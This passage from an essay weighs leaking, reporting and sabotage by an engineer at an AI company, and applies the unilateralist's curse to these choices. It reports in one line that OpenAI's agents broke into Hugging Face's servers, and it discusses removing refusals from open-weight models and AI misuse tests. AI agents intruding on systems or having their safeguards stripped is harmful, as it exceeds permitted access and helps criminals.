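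Accepting a very severe penalty may not be better evidence of sincerity than accepting a lesser one. Suppose 100 workers want to expose a wrong for good reasons and another 100 want to do it out of spite. If workers lose their jobs for making a named disclosure, perhaps 40 of the sincere workers and 10 of the spiteful ones will still speak, so 80 per cent of those who speak are sincere. If they face decades in prison instead, perhaps 4 sincere workers and 1 spiteful one will speak. The proportion is still 80 per cent, but the public loses 36 of the 40 sincere disclosures.

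The duty to accept consequences is also ambiguous. It could mean submitting to arrest, pleading guilty, offering no defence, or not complaining about the sentence. In later work cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Delmas argues that only submission to arrest necessarily follows from a duty not to evade the law. A defendant who pleads not guilty and explains her reasons may get a better hearing for them. Even the duty to submit to arrest is doubtful when the proceedings are secret or arbitrary. The political theorist William Scheuerman, quoted by Santoro and Kumar, warns that a dissenter who takes part in such proceedings risks becoming complicit in the state's assault on the rule of law.

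In her 2015 article, Delmas considers the objection that disclosing state secrets is uncivil because the person gives no warning and may flee. She answers that civility is desirable but not necessary to justify civil disobedience, let alone a disclosure. Accepting punishment shows commitment and helps the public see an illegal act as a message. But someone who discloses wrongdoing is already addressing the public, and can show commitment in other ways, as Snowden did by giving up his life at home.

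She extends this defence to anonymous sources because of what they stand to lose. The activists who broke into an FBI office and exposed the bureau's spying on dissident groups hid their identities for 40 years. Mark Felt, the FBI official known as "Deep Throat" who helped the *Washington Post* investigate Watergate, stayed anonymous for more than 30. President Nixon had passed him over for FBI director. Readers at the time could not consider whether resentment had affected what he told the newspaper, but the reporters knew who he was and could seek confirmation elsewhere.

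Delmas's argument excuses anonymity but doesn't replace the accountability that is lost when no one knows who acted. Fear of retaliation is a good reason for the engineer to hide her name from her employer, but a weaker reason to hide it from a regulator that can keep it confidential. If no trustworthy regulator exists, she can at least tell a reporter who she is.

### Ellsberg and Snowden

Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, worked on a secret government history of the Vietnam War that became known as the Pentagon Papers. He tried to interest members of Congress in it and then gave most of it to the *New York Times*, which began publishing in June 1971. He held back four volumes on diplomatic negotiations because he did not want to hinder efforts to end the war. After about two weeks in hiding, during which other newspapers received copies, he surrendered to the authorities in Boston and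 said he was prepared to answer for his decision.

Ellsberg therefore comes close to Rawls's model, although he copied the papers secretly and gave no warning. He faced charges carrying up to 115 years in prison. In 1973 a judge dismissed them because of serious government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Earlier in the trial, when Ellsberg's lawyer asked him why he had copied the papers, the judge would not let him answer. Ellsberg had submitted to a court, but the court was examining only whether he had broken the law. It did not consider whether he had been right to do so, or whether he should have given more weight to colleagues who knew the same secrets and kept them.

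Snowden flew to Hong Kong before journalists published anything. He identified himself on 9 June 2013, four days after the first story appeared, and explained his reasons in a filmed interview. He has lived in Russia since that summer and has not stood trial on the US charges against him.

Ellsberg and Snowden were about equally open about what they did. Both acted secretly at first and later gave their names and reasons. They differ more on accountability, because Ellsberg put himself within reach of people who could question and punish him and Snowden did not.

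Ellsberg defended Snowden's decision to leave in the *Washington Post* in 2013. He wrote that he had been free on bail throughout his own prosecution and able to speak to the press, but he expected the government to hold Snowden in isolation. Snowden would also have had no public-interest defence to the main charges. Delmas thinks courts should offer one, and if they did, a leaker would have a weaker excuse for fleeing.

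She is right that exile is evidence of Snowden's sincerity, since he gave up a great deal. But losing his home is different from answering questions about what he did. A cross-examiner could have asked why he took so many documents and whether he needed each one to reveal the surveillance of citizens. Snowden has answered many questions from journalists, but he could choose his interviews, and nobody could compel him to produce evidence.

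### Sagar on leakers and editors

Rahul Sagar thinks democracies depend on unauthorised disclosures but have good reason to worry about the people who make them. According to the CIA's review of his book *Secrets and Leaks*, he argues that Congress cannot supervise secret intelligence work in advance, because it relies on the executive for information, but does better at investigating what leaks and whistleblowers reveal. According to Inside Story, he also values leaks because regulators tend to identify with the people they oversee, whereas leakers are scattered and act separately, so an agency cannot win them over in the same way.

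That independence is also his main worry. No one elected the leaker or the journalist, and citizens who dislike their choices cannot vote them out. The Claremont Review of Books, summarising his argument, calls them "self-appointed, private arbiters". Philosophy Talk's *Edward Snowden and the Ethics of Whistleblowing* (2015) raises a similar worry about lone individuals deciding which government secrets to keep, although its author admires whistleblowers' courage.

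Sagar reserves the word "leak" for anonymous disclosures and calls named, public ones whistleblowing. The New Statesman (2013) explains his view that anonymous leaks add another layer of secrecy. If too many secrets come out this way, people struggle to tell a real conspiracy from the concealment of an embarrassing mistake.

According to Lawfare, Sagar sets five conditions for a justified disclosure. It must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, be as limited as possible, and be made openly. He relaxes the last condition when the disclosure reveals gross wrongdoing. Delmas would excuse anonymity because of the danger to the source, while Sagar excuses it because the public needs the information. An engineer who has a vindictive employer but evidence of only a minor breach might therefore be justified in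 staying anonymous by Delmas's standard but not by Sagar's.

*Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2015) quotes Sagar's charge that Snowden and the journalist Glenn Greenwald showed a "moral absolutism" that disrespected constitutional procedures. It accuses Sagar of caricaturing Snowden and barely mentioning Snowden's own words. This dispute was possible only because Snowden had explained himself in public. Nobody could check a critic's account of an anonymous leaker's reasons in the same way.

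Defenders of leaks reply that the leaker does not decide alone, because an editor also has to agree to publish. Editors can test whether documents are genuine, ask the accused for comment, and remove dangerous details. Delmas cites Alan Rusbridger, then editor of *The Guardian*, who said that his newspaper and others had taken exceptional care in editing Snowden's material. Rusbridger was not a neutral judge, but the newspapers did hold back much of what they had. Editors are also accountable in court, where people they defame can sue them and governments can challenge them. The US government did so in 1971 over the Pentagon Papers, and the Supreme Court let the newspapers publish.

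An editor's judgment is a weaker check if the leaker can try other editors. Suppose a document ought to stay secret, and each editor has a one in five chance of wrongly publishing it. If the leaker tries five editors who judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Manning tried and failed to reach the *New York Times* before turning to WikiLeaks, and Delmas thinks it reasonable to say that Manning and WikiLeaks took too little care in editing the diplomatic cables. Editors also want important stories, so their interests partly match the leaker's.

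Sagar's objection has less force against a leak from a company, whose managers are no more answerable to voters than the leaker is. It regains some force if a regulator has authority over the problem, because the leaker is then bypassing a body that answers to the public. Editors can't help with a leak of model weights, because the weights contain no evidence of wrongdoing for them to select and print. If the engineer posts the weights online herself, nobody reviews her decision first.

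### Covert sabotage and openly announced damage

According to Majalla's *Just and Unjust Leaks*, only a whistleblower's fellow citizens can judge the morality of a disclosure, and only after the fact. They can't judge sabotage that stays hidden. If the engineer secretly spoils the model's training, her colleagues see a model that performs badly but don't know that anyone has objected to it, so they can't answer her or change their minds.

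Engineers who don't know about the sabotage may also draw the wrong conclusion from the damage. Suppose the company was testing a new way to make the model refuse dangerous requests. The engineers might blame that method for the poor results and abandon it, even though it works. The company would then continue with a less safe model, the opposite of what the saboteur wanted.

If the company does suspect sabotage, it will look for someone to blame. A junior colleague who changed the same code that afternoon might lose his job. The engineer would then have to confess or let him take the punishment for her. She could leave an anonymous note saying the damage was deliberate, but this would put everyone with access under suspicion.

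In *Nonviolence versus Capitalism*, Martin observes that saboteurs usually have to plan in secret, because their opponents would otherwise stop them, and that many never admit what they did. He contrasts them with Ploughshares activists, who damage weapons to protest war, for example by denting the nose cone of a nuclear missile with a hammer. These activists also plan in secret, but afterwards they acknowledge responsibility and surrender to the police. Supporters who had no part in the planning can then join in the court case.

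These activists need secrecy only until they have acted. Afterwards everyone knows who did the damage, why they did it and that it was deliberate, so no innocent person comes under suspicion. Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya fall between these activists and the covert saboteur. They damaged the Dakota Access pipeline in secret over several months and publicly claimed responsibility in July 2017, before anyone had charged them. Until then, investigators could have suspected other opponents of the pipeline.

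A saboteur who owns up still needs sufficient grounds for the damage. Martin also suggests asking whether it would be acceptable for the other side to use the same technique. Most peace activists would be glad if anyone destroyed weapons, but they would not want their opponents to spread computer viruses. The engineer could ask a similar question about a colleague who secretly spoils safety tests because he believes people die when the tests delay useful medical models. If she thinks he should have argued his case openly, she needs to explain why she may act differently.

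An open saboteur in her position might block the release, immediately tell the board and the regulator what she had done and why, and wait for the consequences. The company could probably undo the damage quickly, but even a short delay may be enough if the regulator can act in that time. A plan to train the model badly works only while her colleagues believe a false explanation, so she has to keep deceiving them.

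She might intend to confess once the danger has passed. But her colleagues could not know this, and in the meantime they could be working from false results or facing accusations. If investigators found her first, a confession would be much weaker evidence that she had ever meant to answer for what she did.

Davis Lu had no moral cause, so his case serves here only as an example of covert conduct. Lu was a software developer at a company in Ohio that had reduced his responsibilities. He planted hidden code that disrupted its systems and, when the company cut off his access in 2019, locked out thousands of users. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August. An engineer who secretly damaged her company's systems to protect hospitals would have a far better motive, but her colleagues would have no way to know that until she explained herself.

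## Who else is harmed

The users whom Davis Lu's code locked out had no part in his quarrel with his employer. The engineer who found the altered safety filing could also hurt people who did nothing wrong. These may include people named in the documents she discloses, people who depend on the company's service, her coworkers, and victims of criminals who use what she released.

### Intended, foreseen and risked harm

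Suppose a hospital books its appointments with the company's current model, and the engineer shuts down the company's servers to delay the new one. If she wants angry patients to put pressure on the company, she intends to harm them, because their trouble is part of her plan. If she knows that appointments will fail but gains nothing from it, she foresees the harm without intending it. If she has good reason to think that the hospital keeps a backup, she merely risks it. One way to tell whether she intends the harm is to ask whether her plan would still work if the patients suffered nothing.

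Many philosophers think intended harm is harder to justify than foreseen harm, because it uses people as a means. Consequentialists reply that only the size and likelihood of the harm matter. Neither view excuses an engineer just because she meant well. If her sabotage causes a patient to miss a cancer scan, the patient is harmed just as much even if she was targeting only the company.

It also matters whether the people harmed share responsibility for the wrong. The manager who cut the test result can hardly complain if an accurate report damages his reputation. A tester who noticed the cut and kept quiet shares a little of the blame, while a customer who could not have known about it shares none. Even the manager has a complaint if the engineer publishes his home address, because nobody needs it to judge the filing and she could easily have left it out.

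### Delmas on the harm that leaks do

Philosophers of whistleblowing have considered people named in leaked documents more than any other group. Critics say that leaks of state secrets endanger individuals and national security and reduce public trust. Delmas concludes that none of these harms would justify condemning all such leaks.

She accepts that naming undercover agents puts their lives at risk and that revealing planned operations endangers troops, but she replies that leakers can and should edit the material first. This works if the leaker recognises what is dangerous. Names are easy to black out, but the date and place of a meeting may also identify a source to somebody who knows who attended.

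Delmas accepts that states need some secrets for national security but doubts their claims about which ones. For years the tribunals at Guantánamo Bay did not let detainees see the evidence against them, supposedly to protect national security. She argues that security did not suffer when the detainees' trials began to meet minimal standards of fairness after 2006. Officials also said that the Pentagon Papers endangered troops in Vietnam, but no evidence ever confirmed this. Her examples are a good reason to ask officials for proof, but they don't help a leaker tell a false warning from a true one, and Seligman's leak about Japanese codes could have done enormous damage.

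Delmas concedes that leaks reduce trust in government. She thinks this is no loss when the government did not deserve the trust, and that exposing its failures can make it more trustworthy. But distrust can spread to agencies that did nothing wrong, so a leaker should weigh that harm. In her view, some war crimes may be grave enough to expose whatever the consequences, but an official's extramarital affair is not. If the engineer exposes one false filing, people may doubt the safety tests of honest companies. The engineer can limit this doubt by identifying exactly which result is missing and by not claiming that all such tests are worthless.

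### Manning's disclosure and a more selective one

Chelsea Manning's disclosure is a hard case for these replies because it mixed evidence of serious wrongs with much other material. It included a video of a US helicopter attacking unarmed civilians in Baghdad. It also included 250,000 State Department cables, some of which revealed that the Iraqi military had abused prisoners and that the United States had routinely failed to investigate.

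Prosecutors at Manning's trial said that other cables identified people who had spoken to US diplomats in confidence. They argued in closed session that these people risked death, violence or prison in their own countries. They also predicted that human-rights activists would become afraid to ask the State Department for help. They did not say publicly how many people were in danger. Defence witnesses, including a former chief prosecutor at Guantánamo, argued that the leaks had not endangered national security. The court acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy but convicted her on 20 other counts.

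Delmas finds no sign that the cables harmed the United States beyond embarrassing it, so her reply on national security holds up fairly well. The danger to individuals is harder to dismiss, because harm to an informant abroad could easily go unnoticed, and an activist who decides not to visit an embassy leaves no record. Nothing suggests that Manning wanted to hurt these people, but the danger to them was foreseeable, and they were not responsible for the abuses she exposed.

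Manning could have disclosed only the video, the casualty figures, and the cables about prisoners with the names removed. She could not have checked everything she took, because reading 250,000 cables at five minutes each would take one person more than ten working years. Someone who discloses more than she can read relies on others to handle the rest carefully.

Her defenders can reply that some wrongs become visible only in a large collection of records. For example, nobody can count a war's dead from a handful of reports. That is a reason to give the collection to a careful recipient, who can publish the total without the underlying records. Delmas finds Snowden's release through journalists quite exemplary. But the people named in such a collection still depend on the journalists to keep it safe.

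Delmas concludes that Manning's lack of care taints the justification for her act but does not necessarily defeat it, because the public debate gained so much. Delmas treats the disclosure as a single act, but most of the benefit she describes came from material that could be released without exposing anyone who had confided in a diplomat. Releasing the video can therefore be justified even if releasing the unedited cables is not.

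### Three protests by software authors

Users of a service usually have no warning of a disruption and no say in it. Three programmers harmed users when they disrupted their own software for a cause, because other people's programs relied on it. None of the three was employed by the organisation he opposed, so they were not saboteurs from within, but their acts affected users in much the same way as sabotage by an insider.

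In September 2019 Seth Vargo learned that Chef, a software company he used to work for, had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The contract was worth $95,500 for a year, according to Business Insider's *IT automation startup Chef says it will not renew its contract* (2019). Vargo told Motherboard that he could not be complicit in what he considered evil. He publicly asked Chef to respond and, after what he said were 72 hours of silence, withdrew an add-on he had written for Chef's software.

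In *Chef’s Position on Customer Engagement in the Public and Private Sectors*, Chef's chief executive, Crist (2019), told employees that the withdrawal had affected working systems at some customers. Chef soon restored the code from an earlier version. ICE did not respond to Motherboard, so it is unclear whether the agency lost service. Customers who had nothing to do with the contract did lose service, although some of the affected developers supported Vargo.

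In *Chef Sugar*, his notice to users, Vargo gave his reason, apologised for disrupting their work, and offered to restore the code if Chef cancelled the contract, so he foresaw the harm. It is less clear whether he intended it. He could have announced a date for the withdrawal, which would have let customers make copies and avoid an outage. He would still have stopped contributing to Chef's work, but he would have put much less pressure on the company. To the extent that he wanted that pressure, he was using the customers' trouble to create it.

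Within days, Chef changed course and told staff it would fulfil its contracts with ICE and the US border agency but not renew them. It also promised to give charities an amount equal to its 2019 revenue from the two agencies. The outage may have hastened this decision, but Crist also thanked the many employees who had argued for a change over the past year, so it is unclear whether the customers' losses were necessary to bring it about.

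The damage spread much more widely in January 2022, when Marak Squires deliberately broke two free packages, colors.js and faker.js. According to Corbet's summary in *Dev corrupts NPM libs 'colors' and 'faker' breaking thousands of apps* (2022), he was apparently retaliating against large companies that used free software without giving enough back. But research!rsc's *What NPM Should Do Today To Stop A New Colors Attack Tomorrow* (2022) counted almost 19,000 other packages that relied directly on colors.js, and at least 42,000 more that relied on it indirectly. The sabotage broke an Amazon tool, so it did affect at least one large company, but it also affected developers who had merely installed somebody else's program that weekend.

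The harm was mild, since the changed code only printed garbage on the screen. Users could have protected themselves by refusing untested updates, and the free licence gave them no guarantee. At most, this makes them a little careless, not responsible for how large companies treat volunteers. Squires seems to have intended the breakage, since he needed it to draw attention.

The 2022 case of node-ipc is the worst of the three. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the package's maintainer added code that tried to overwrite the files of users who appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. Here the maintainer's purpose was to harm users. A user's location is very poor evidence of responsibility for a war, and the code would have targeted a Belarusian dissident as readily as an official. The Open Source Initiative wrote in *Open source ‘protestware’ harms Open Source* that the code "harms peacemakers as much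 as the warmongers".

The number of people who lost files is unknown. One user claimed that the code had destroyed an American charity's evidence of war crimes, but later withdrew the post. Gordon (2022) reports in *Russia’s largest bank tells its clients to delay downloading software updates* that no organisation has substantiated the claim. The bank's advice may lead to further harm, because updates often repair security faults and people who delay them out of fear may be easier to attack.

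Cheong, Kula and Treude (2023), in *Ethical Considerations Towards Protestware*, distinguish malignant protest software, which deliberately damages or takes over a user's device, from benign protest software, which spreads a message without doing harm. The maintainer of node-ipc added destructive code to it, but soon removed that code and wrote a module that only left a message of peace on users' desktops. He could protest that way, so he had no need to destroy anyone's files.

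### Colleagues

Colleagues usually have to repair the damage. At Chef, the whole team worked to restore service, and that team probably included people who had opposed the ICE contract from inside. An engineer who disrupts her company's systems may likewise make her allies work through a weekend, and make their objections look like part of the same attack.

A justified report can hurt colleagues too. If customers leave after the regulator exposes the false filing, the company may dismiss cleaners and junior programmers who never heard of it. The engineer foresees this harm but does not intend it. The harm is also a weak reason for silence, because the company has no right to protect those jobs by deceiving the regulator. But if she publishes an entire email archive, her colleagues lose their privacy for no reason connected to the filing, and she could have spared them by selecting the few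 relevant messages.

Mule Design's *Is Sabotage Ethical?* argues that sabotage is ethical only when no better option is available, and that technology workers, unlike people living under Nazi occupation, can leave their jobs. Requiring that the saboteur have no better option is reasonable, but it doesn't account for harm to bystanders. A worker who had no other option could still do more harm to colleagues and users than the sabotage was worth.

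### What strangers do with released weights

Someone who posts a model's weights online does no harm until others choose to misuse them. A criminal who uses the model to attack a hospital is most to blame, but the leaker shares responsibility if she could foresee that somebody would do it, and with a public release she usually can. If a million people download the weights and one in 100,000 wants to do serious harm, that is ten people. Their victims had no part in the company's wrongdoing and cannot protect themselves from a leak they may never hear about.

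Developers of closed models, which users can reach only through the company, commonly train them to be safer, screen content automatically, and enforce rules on users, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A leaked copy runs without the screening or the enforcement. Even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken the remaining safeguards when they train a model for something else, as the Centre for Future Generations points out.

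The best evidence about misuse comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that people had altered with one popular technique for removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. The listings show how readily people remove safeguards, but they do not measure how often the altered models are used in crimes. The same NPR report, as carried by Michigan Public, describes the evidence of how people use these models as growing but anecdotal. In one case, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used such a model to research a bombing.

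*An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports more than 20,000 tests of 14 models by UK AISI, a British government body that studies AI risks. The tests involved romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. Of the models' answers, 88.5 per cent scored low on whether a fraudster could act on them directly. Only 5 to 7 per cent looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. Larger and newer models did not give consistently more help. The tests covered only text and did not measure how many people lost money. Still, they suggest that removing safeguards can matter more than making a model more capable, so a leaked model could do harm even if it is not the best available.

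A leaker could answer that criminals already have other models. The harm she adds depends on what people can do with her model that they couldn't do with those. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes a test of one of the company's open-weight models. Researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and it still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. This is only partly reassuring, since criminals could not remove o3's safeguards or run it unobserved. Still, a developer can run this kind of worst-case test before release, which a lone engineer with a copy of the weights probably cannot do.

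### Whether open weights help defenders

Access to weights also protects people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists safety research and decentralised power among the benefits of open-weight models, though it warns that some models might enable acute misuse even with safeguards. Researchers who hold the weights can study a model directly and repeat one another's experiments without a company's permission.

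After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models in its investigation, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the investigators turned to open-weight models. That same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders need tools comparable to those of attackers. Some signatories profit when more people run AI models, but the Hugging Face case supports their argument.

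Hugging Face's investigators used models that developers had chosen to publish, so their case does less to support a leak. A leaked model would help defenders only if it could do something the published models could not, and then it would give attackers the same advantage. Defenders also need time, because thousands of hospitals may have to repair their networks, while a criminal needs to find only one that has not. A company can give defenders access before everyone else, but a public leak gives everyone access at once.

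People also misuse closed models. CBS News reports that Anthropic found users using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could detect this, ban the accounts and report them because it ran the models itself. The engineer's company could not do this with leaked copies.

### When a report exposes a witness

A report to a regulator usually does the least harm to third parties. Few people see it, and they can keep its contents, including any names, confidential. Customers keep their service while the regulator investigates.

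The main exception is a witness. Suppose the engineer attaches a message in which a junior colleague mentions seeing the manager cut the result. When the regulator questions the manager, the manager may guess who wrote the message, even if nobody tells him. Lawful channels do not always prevent retaliation, as Thomas Drake's case shows, so the colleague could lose his job although he never chose to blow the whistle or accept that risk.

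The engineer can ask her colleague first, if that is safe. She can leave his message out if the two versions of the filing prove the point without it. If the regulator needs the message, she can say which records to request from the company, so that it arrives among many others instead of at the centre of her complaint. None of these steps fully protects him if he was the only person in the room.

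A regulator can also harm users, for example by ordering the company to withdraw a model that clinics rely on. But it can hear from the clinics first and give them time to switch, which a secret saboteur cannot do.

Third parties can also be harmed when a worker reports a real danger and the regulator does nothing. They include the patients whom a faster warning would have protected. If the company is about to release the model and the regulator will not answer, giving a newspaper the missing test result, without names or the prompts that produced it, may leave fewer people hurt than filing a second report.

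## How much to discount one's own judgment when many others could act

An engineer who compares these harms relies on her own estimates, which may be wrong. If nobody else can act, she is as likely to err by doing too little as by doing too much. The unilateralist's curse arises when other people could act too. Suppose 20 people at the company can copy the model's weights. All of them want what is best for the public, and each decides alone whether to release the weights. The weights will get out if just one person decides to release them, even if the other 19 decide against it.

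In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse what they call unilateralist situations, in which any member of a group can cause or prevent something regardless of what the others think. They compare the problem to an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value, and so pays too much. In one of their examples, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced rabbits. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from Europe, expecting them to do little harm, and they became one of the country's worst pests.

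### How the risk grows with the group

Let V be the true value of an act for everyone it affects, with harm counting as negative. Nobody knows V, so each person estimates it and acts if her estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within one unit of V.

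Now suppose that V is −1, so that the act does as much harm as the size of a typical error. A person wrongly approves of it if her error is greater than +1. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that she approves is:

p = 1 − F(−V) = 1 − F(1) = 1 − 0.841 = 0.159

One person alone would therefore make this mistake 15.9 per cent of the time. In a group of N people, the harmful act fails to happen only if all of them reject it. Their errors are independent, so the chance of that is 0.841 multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one person acts is:

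P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ = 1 − 0.841ᴺ

| People able to act | Chance that at least one wrongly acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

Nobody in this group is selfish or tends to be too optimistic. The average of the 20 estimates would probably be close to the truth. But it takes only one person to act, and the highest of the 20 estimates will typically be almost 1.9 units too high.

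The risk also depends on how large the harm is relative to people's errors in judging it. If the act were worth −3, the chance that at least one of the 20 would go ahead is only 2.7 per cent, because hardly anyone makes a mistake that large. If typical errors were also three times as large, the chance would be 96.8 per cent again. A group is therefore fairly safe from acts that almost anyone can see are terrible, but much less safe from acts whose effects are hard to judge. Leaking a new AI model's weights is one such act, because it is hard to predict what strangers will do with them.

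This problem does not arise with good acts. If releasing something would be worth +1, it would go unreleased only if all 20 people underrated it, which almost never happens.

### Three ways to correct the bias

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity. Under it, people acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less ready to act alone, enough that the group's bias would be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. The principle does not require anyone to believe that the majority is right. They suggest three ways of following it.

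The simplest approach is for the people who could act to share information and reasons before anyone does. One colleague may know that an engineer's alarming test result came from a faulty test, and another may know of a danger she has missed. But people who could leak the same secret may not know who the others are, and discussing it may spread the secret. They may also still disagree after hearing the same arguments.

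Colleagues can discuss a company's general policy more easily because they don't have to reveal secrets to do so. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that in summer 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for AI development to be deliberately paced. Their number doesn't prove the signers right, but none of them forced their view on the others by acting alone.

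Each person can also correct her own estimate. The engineer's decision matters only if the other 19 would all refrain, since otherwise a colleague will release the weights anyway. She should therefore ask how good the act would look if she knew that 19 people with similar information had all decided against it. Sensible bidders at auctions similarly bid less than they think the object is worth.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much people should correct their judgment under some strong assumptions. They assume that the true values of possible acts average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and that people's errors in estimating those values are independent and have the same spread. They also assume that everyone knows this and uses the same threshold for acting. If only one person could act, she should do so on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for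 an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four could, at least 1.

With four people and an act worth −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that somebody acts from 49.9 to 8.8 per cent. A good act, worth +1, would still happen about 94 per cent of the time. The exact thresholds would differ for a real company, where nobody knows how many others might act or how large their errors are. But even a few other potential leakers give the engineer reason to demand a much stronger case than she would need if she were the only one.

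The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the unilateralist's curse applies in full only to people who act on their first impressions. But if everyone took the others' inaction as evidence that the act was bad, nobody would ever act, and their inaction would then be evidence of nothing. In the essay's model, the stable solution is for people with a favourable impression to act only some of the time. With 15 people whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, each should act on a favourable impression with a probability of about 15 per cent. If the act was harmful, someone would still do it about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone followed their first impression. A majority vote would get it wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

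Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that in a simple case a worker would gain nothing by making an exception for herself while the others stay cautious. If people have the same aims and equally good information but can't communicate, and all follow the best shared strategy, no one can improve the expected result by departing from it alone.

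The third way is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". They illustrate it with a deliberately silly rule under which only the tallest person may decide. If 20 people followed that rule, a harmful act worth −1 would happen 15.9 per cent of the time instead of 96.8 per cent, because only one person's error would count. A majority vote is better still, since a majority of five people with these errors would wrongly approve the act only about 3 per cent of the time. If they can't hold a vote, each can try to imagine how it would go.

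People can also defer to a law or an institution, or set up a new procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the next February.

A duty not to do what one thinks is right may seem odd, and Garcia (2022), in *Rethinking Acts of Conscience*, calls this the paradox of conscience. He argues that society would break down if everyone always followed their own conscience, but that people who always obeyed authority might end up serving an evil regime. He therefore treats both following one's conscience and maintaining the social order as duties that other duties can outweigh. On this view, the engineer has a reason to defer to a regulator, but she would not have to defer if the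 regulator were helping the company hide the danger.

### What this means for leaking, reporting and sabotage

The calculations below all use 20 people, independent errors, and acts worth either −1 or +1. They show how the method of deciding affects the risk of a mistake, but they don't predict how often mistakes happen at real companies.

Leaking weights fits the basic model almost exactly, because any of the 20 people can do it, nobody reviews the decision, and nobody can reverse it. If the release is harmful, the chance that at least one of them will wrongly leak the weights is 96.8 per cent.

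A leak to a newspaper also requires an editor's agreement. If the leaker approaches one editor, who independently makes the same kind of mistake 15.9 per cent of the time, the chance of wrongful publication falls to about 15 per cent, but it rises again if she keeps trying other editors. Bostrom and colleagues note that journalists face the same problem among themselves, because only one outlet needs to decide that the public interest outweighs the risk.

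Reporting to a regulator is a way of deferring to an institution. The engineer can remain convinced that the company is doing wrong, but she lets someone else decide whether to intervene. Suppose that intervention would do more harm than good. The chance that at least one of the 20 workers reports anyway is still 96.8 per cent. If the regulator then makes its own independent mistake 15.9 per cent of the time, the chance of a wrongful intervention is:

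0.968 × 0.159 = 0.154, or about 15.4 per cent

When a regulator decides whether to intervene, the number of workers who could report hardly matters. Even with a thousand of them, the chance of a wrongful intervention would be no higher than the regulator's own error rate of 15.9 per cent. With the same error rate, the regulator would also block 15.9 per cent of good interventions, but a worker whose report fails can usually come back with better evidence.

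Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug, though a computer screening suggests possible side effects. She should almost certainly pass it on to the next stage, because later stages exist to find such problems. An engineer with reasonable but incomplete evidence of a false filing is in a similar position.

Deferring to national laws works less well when several regulators can each act alone. If any one of five countries could stop a model's release worldwide, the most worried regulator would decide for all of them. Likewise, the least worried regulator would decide if each country could allow something whose effects cross borders. Bostrom and colleagues warn that in such cases deference may only move the problem from individuals to governments.

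Sabotage usually creates a spoiler case, in which any one person can stop something good that the others would continue. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay. If a project is worth +1, each of the 20 workers has a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so the chance that at least one of them sabotages it is again 96.8 per cent. A harmful project would also be sabotaged almost every time, so sabotage by whoever is most worried would do little to separate bad projects from good ones.

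If the company can repair the damage and recover nine tenths of the project's value, the average loss falls from about 0.97 units to about 0.1. But it may have to repair the model more than once if another worker attacks it again, and Bostrom and colleagues mention that people who disagree could end up in a damaging tug-of-war. A commenter on *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* adds that a veto achieves less when somebody else can get the same result another way. For example, an engineer who wrecks her company's model cannot stop a competitor from releasing a similar one.

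The company's decision may have the same bias. If five companies could each release a harmful model worth −1, the chance that at least one would wrongly do so is 57.8 per cent. Armstrong thinks large technology companies should consider the unilateralist's curse before releasing anything that regulators would find hard to withdraw. An engineer who doubts her own judgment therefore has no special reason to trust her employer's. But she should not expect sabotage to correct her employer's mistake, because it lets the most pessimistic worker decide instead of the most optimistic company, whereas a regulator can check both.

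### When people make the same mistake

All these calculations assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely among colleagues who use the same tests and read the same research. If all 20 engineers relied on one faulty test, they might all be wrong.

Shared errors make a reckless leak less likely. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model in which part of each judge's error is common to the whole group and the rest belongs to that judge alone. Applying their formula to the 20 engineers and an act worth −1 gives the following results:

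| Correlation between their errors | Chance that at least one wrongly acts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.8% |
| 0.2 | about 85% |
| 0.5 | about 65% |
| 1 | 15.9% |

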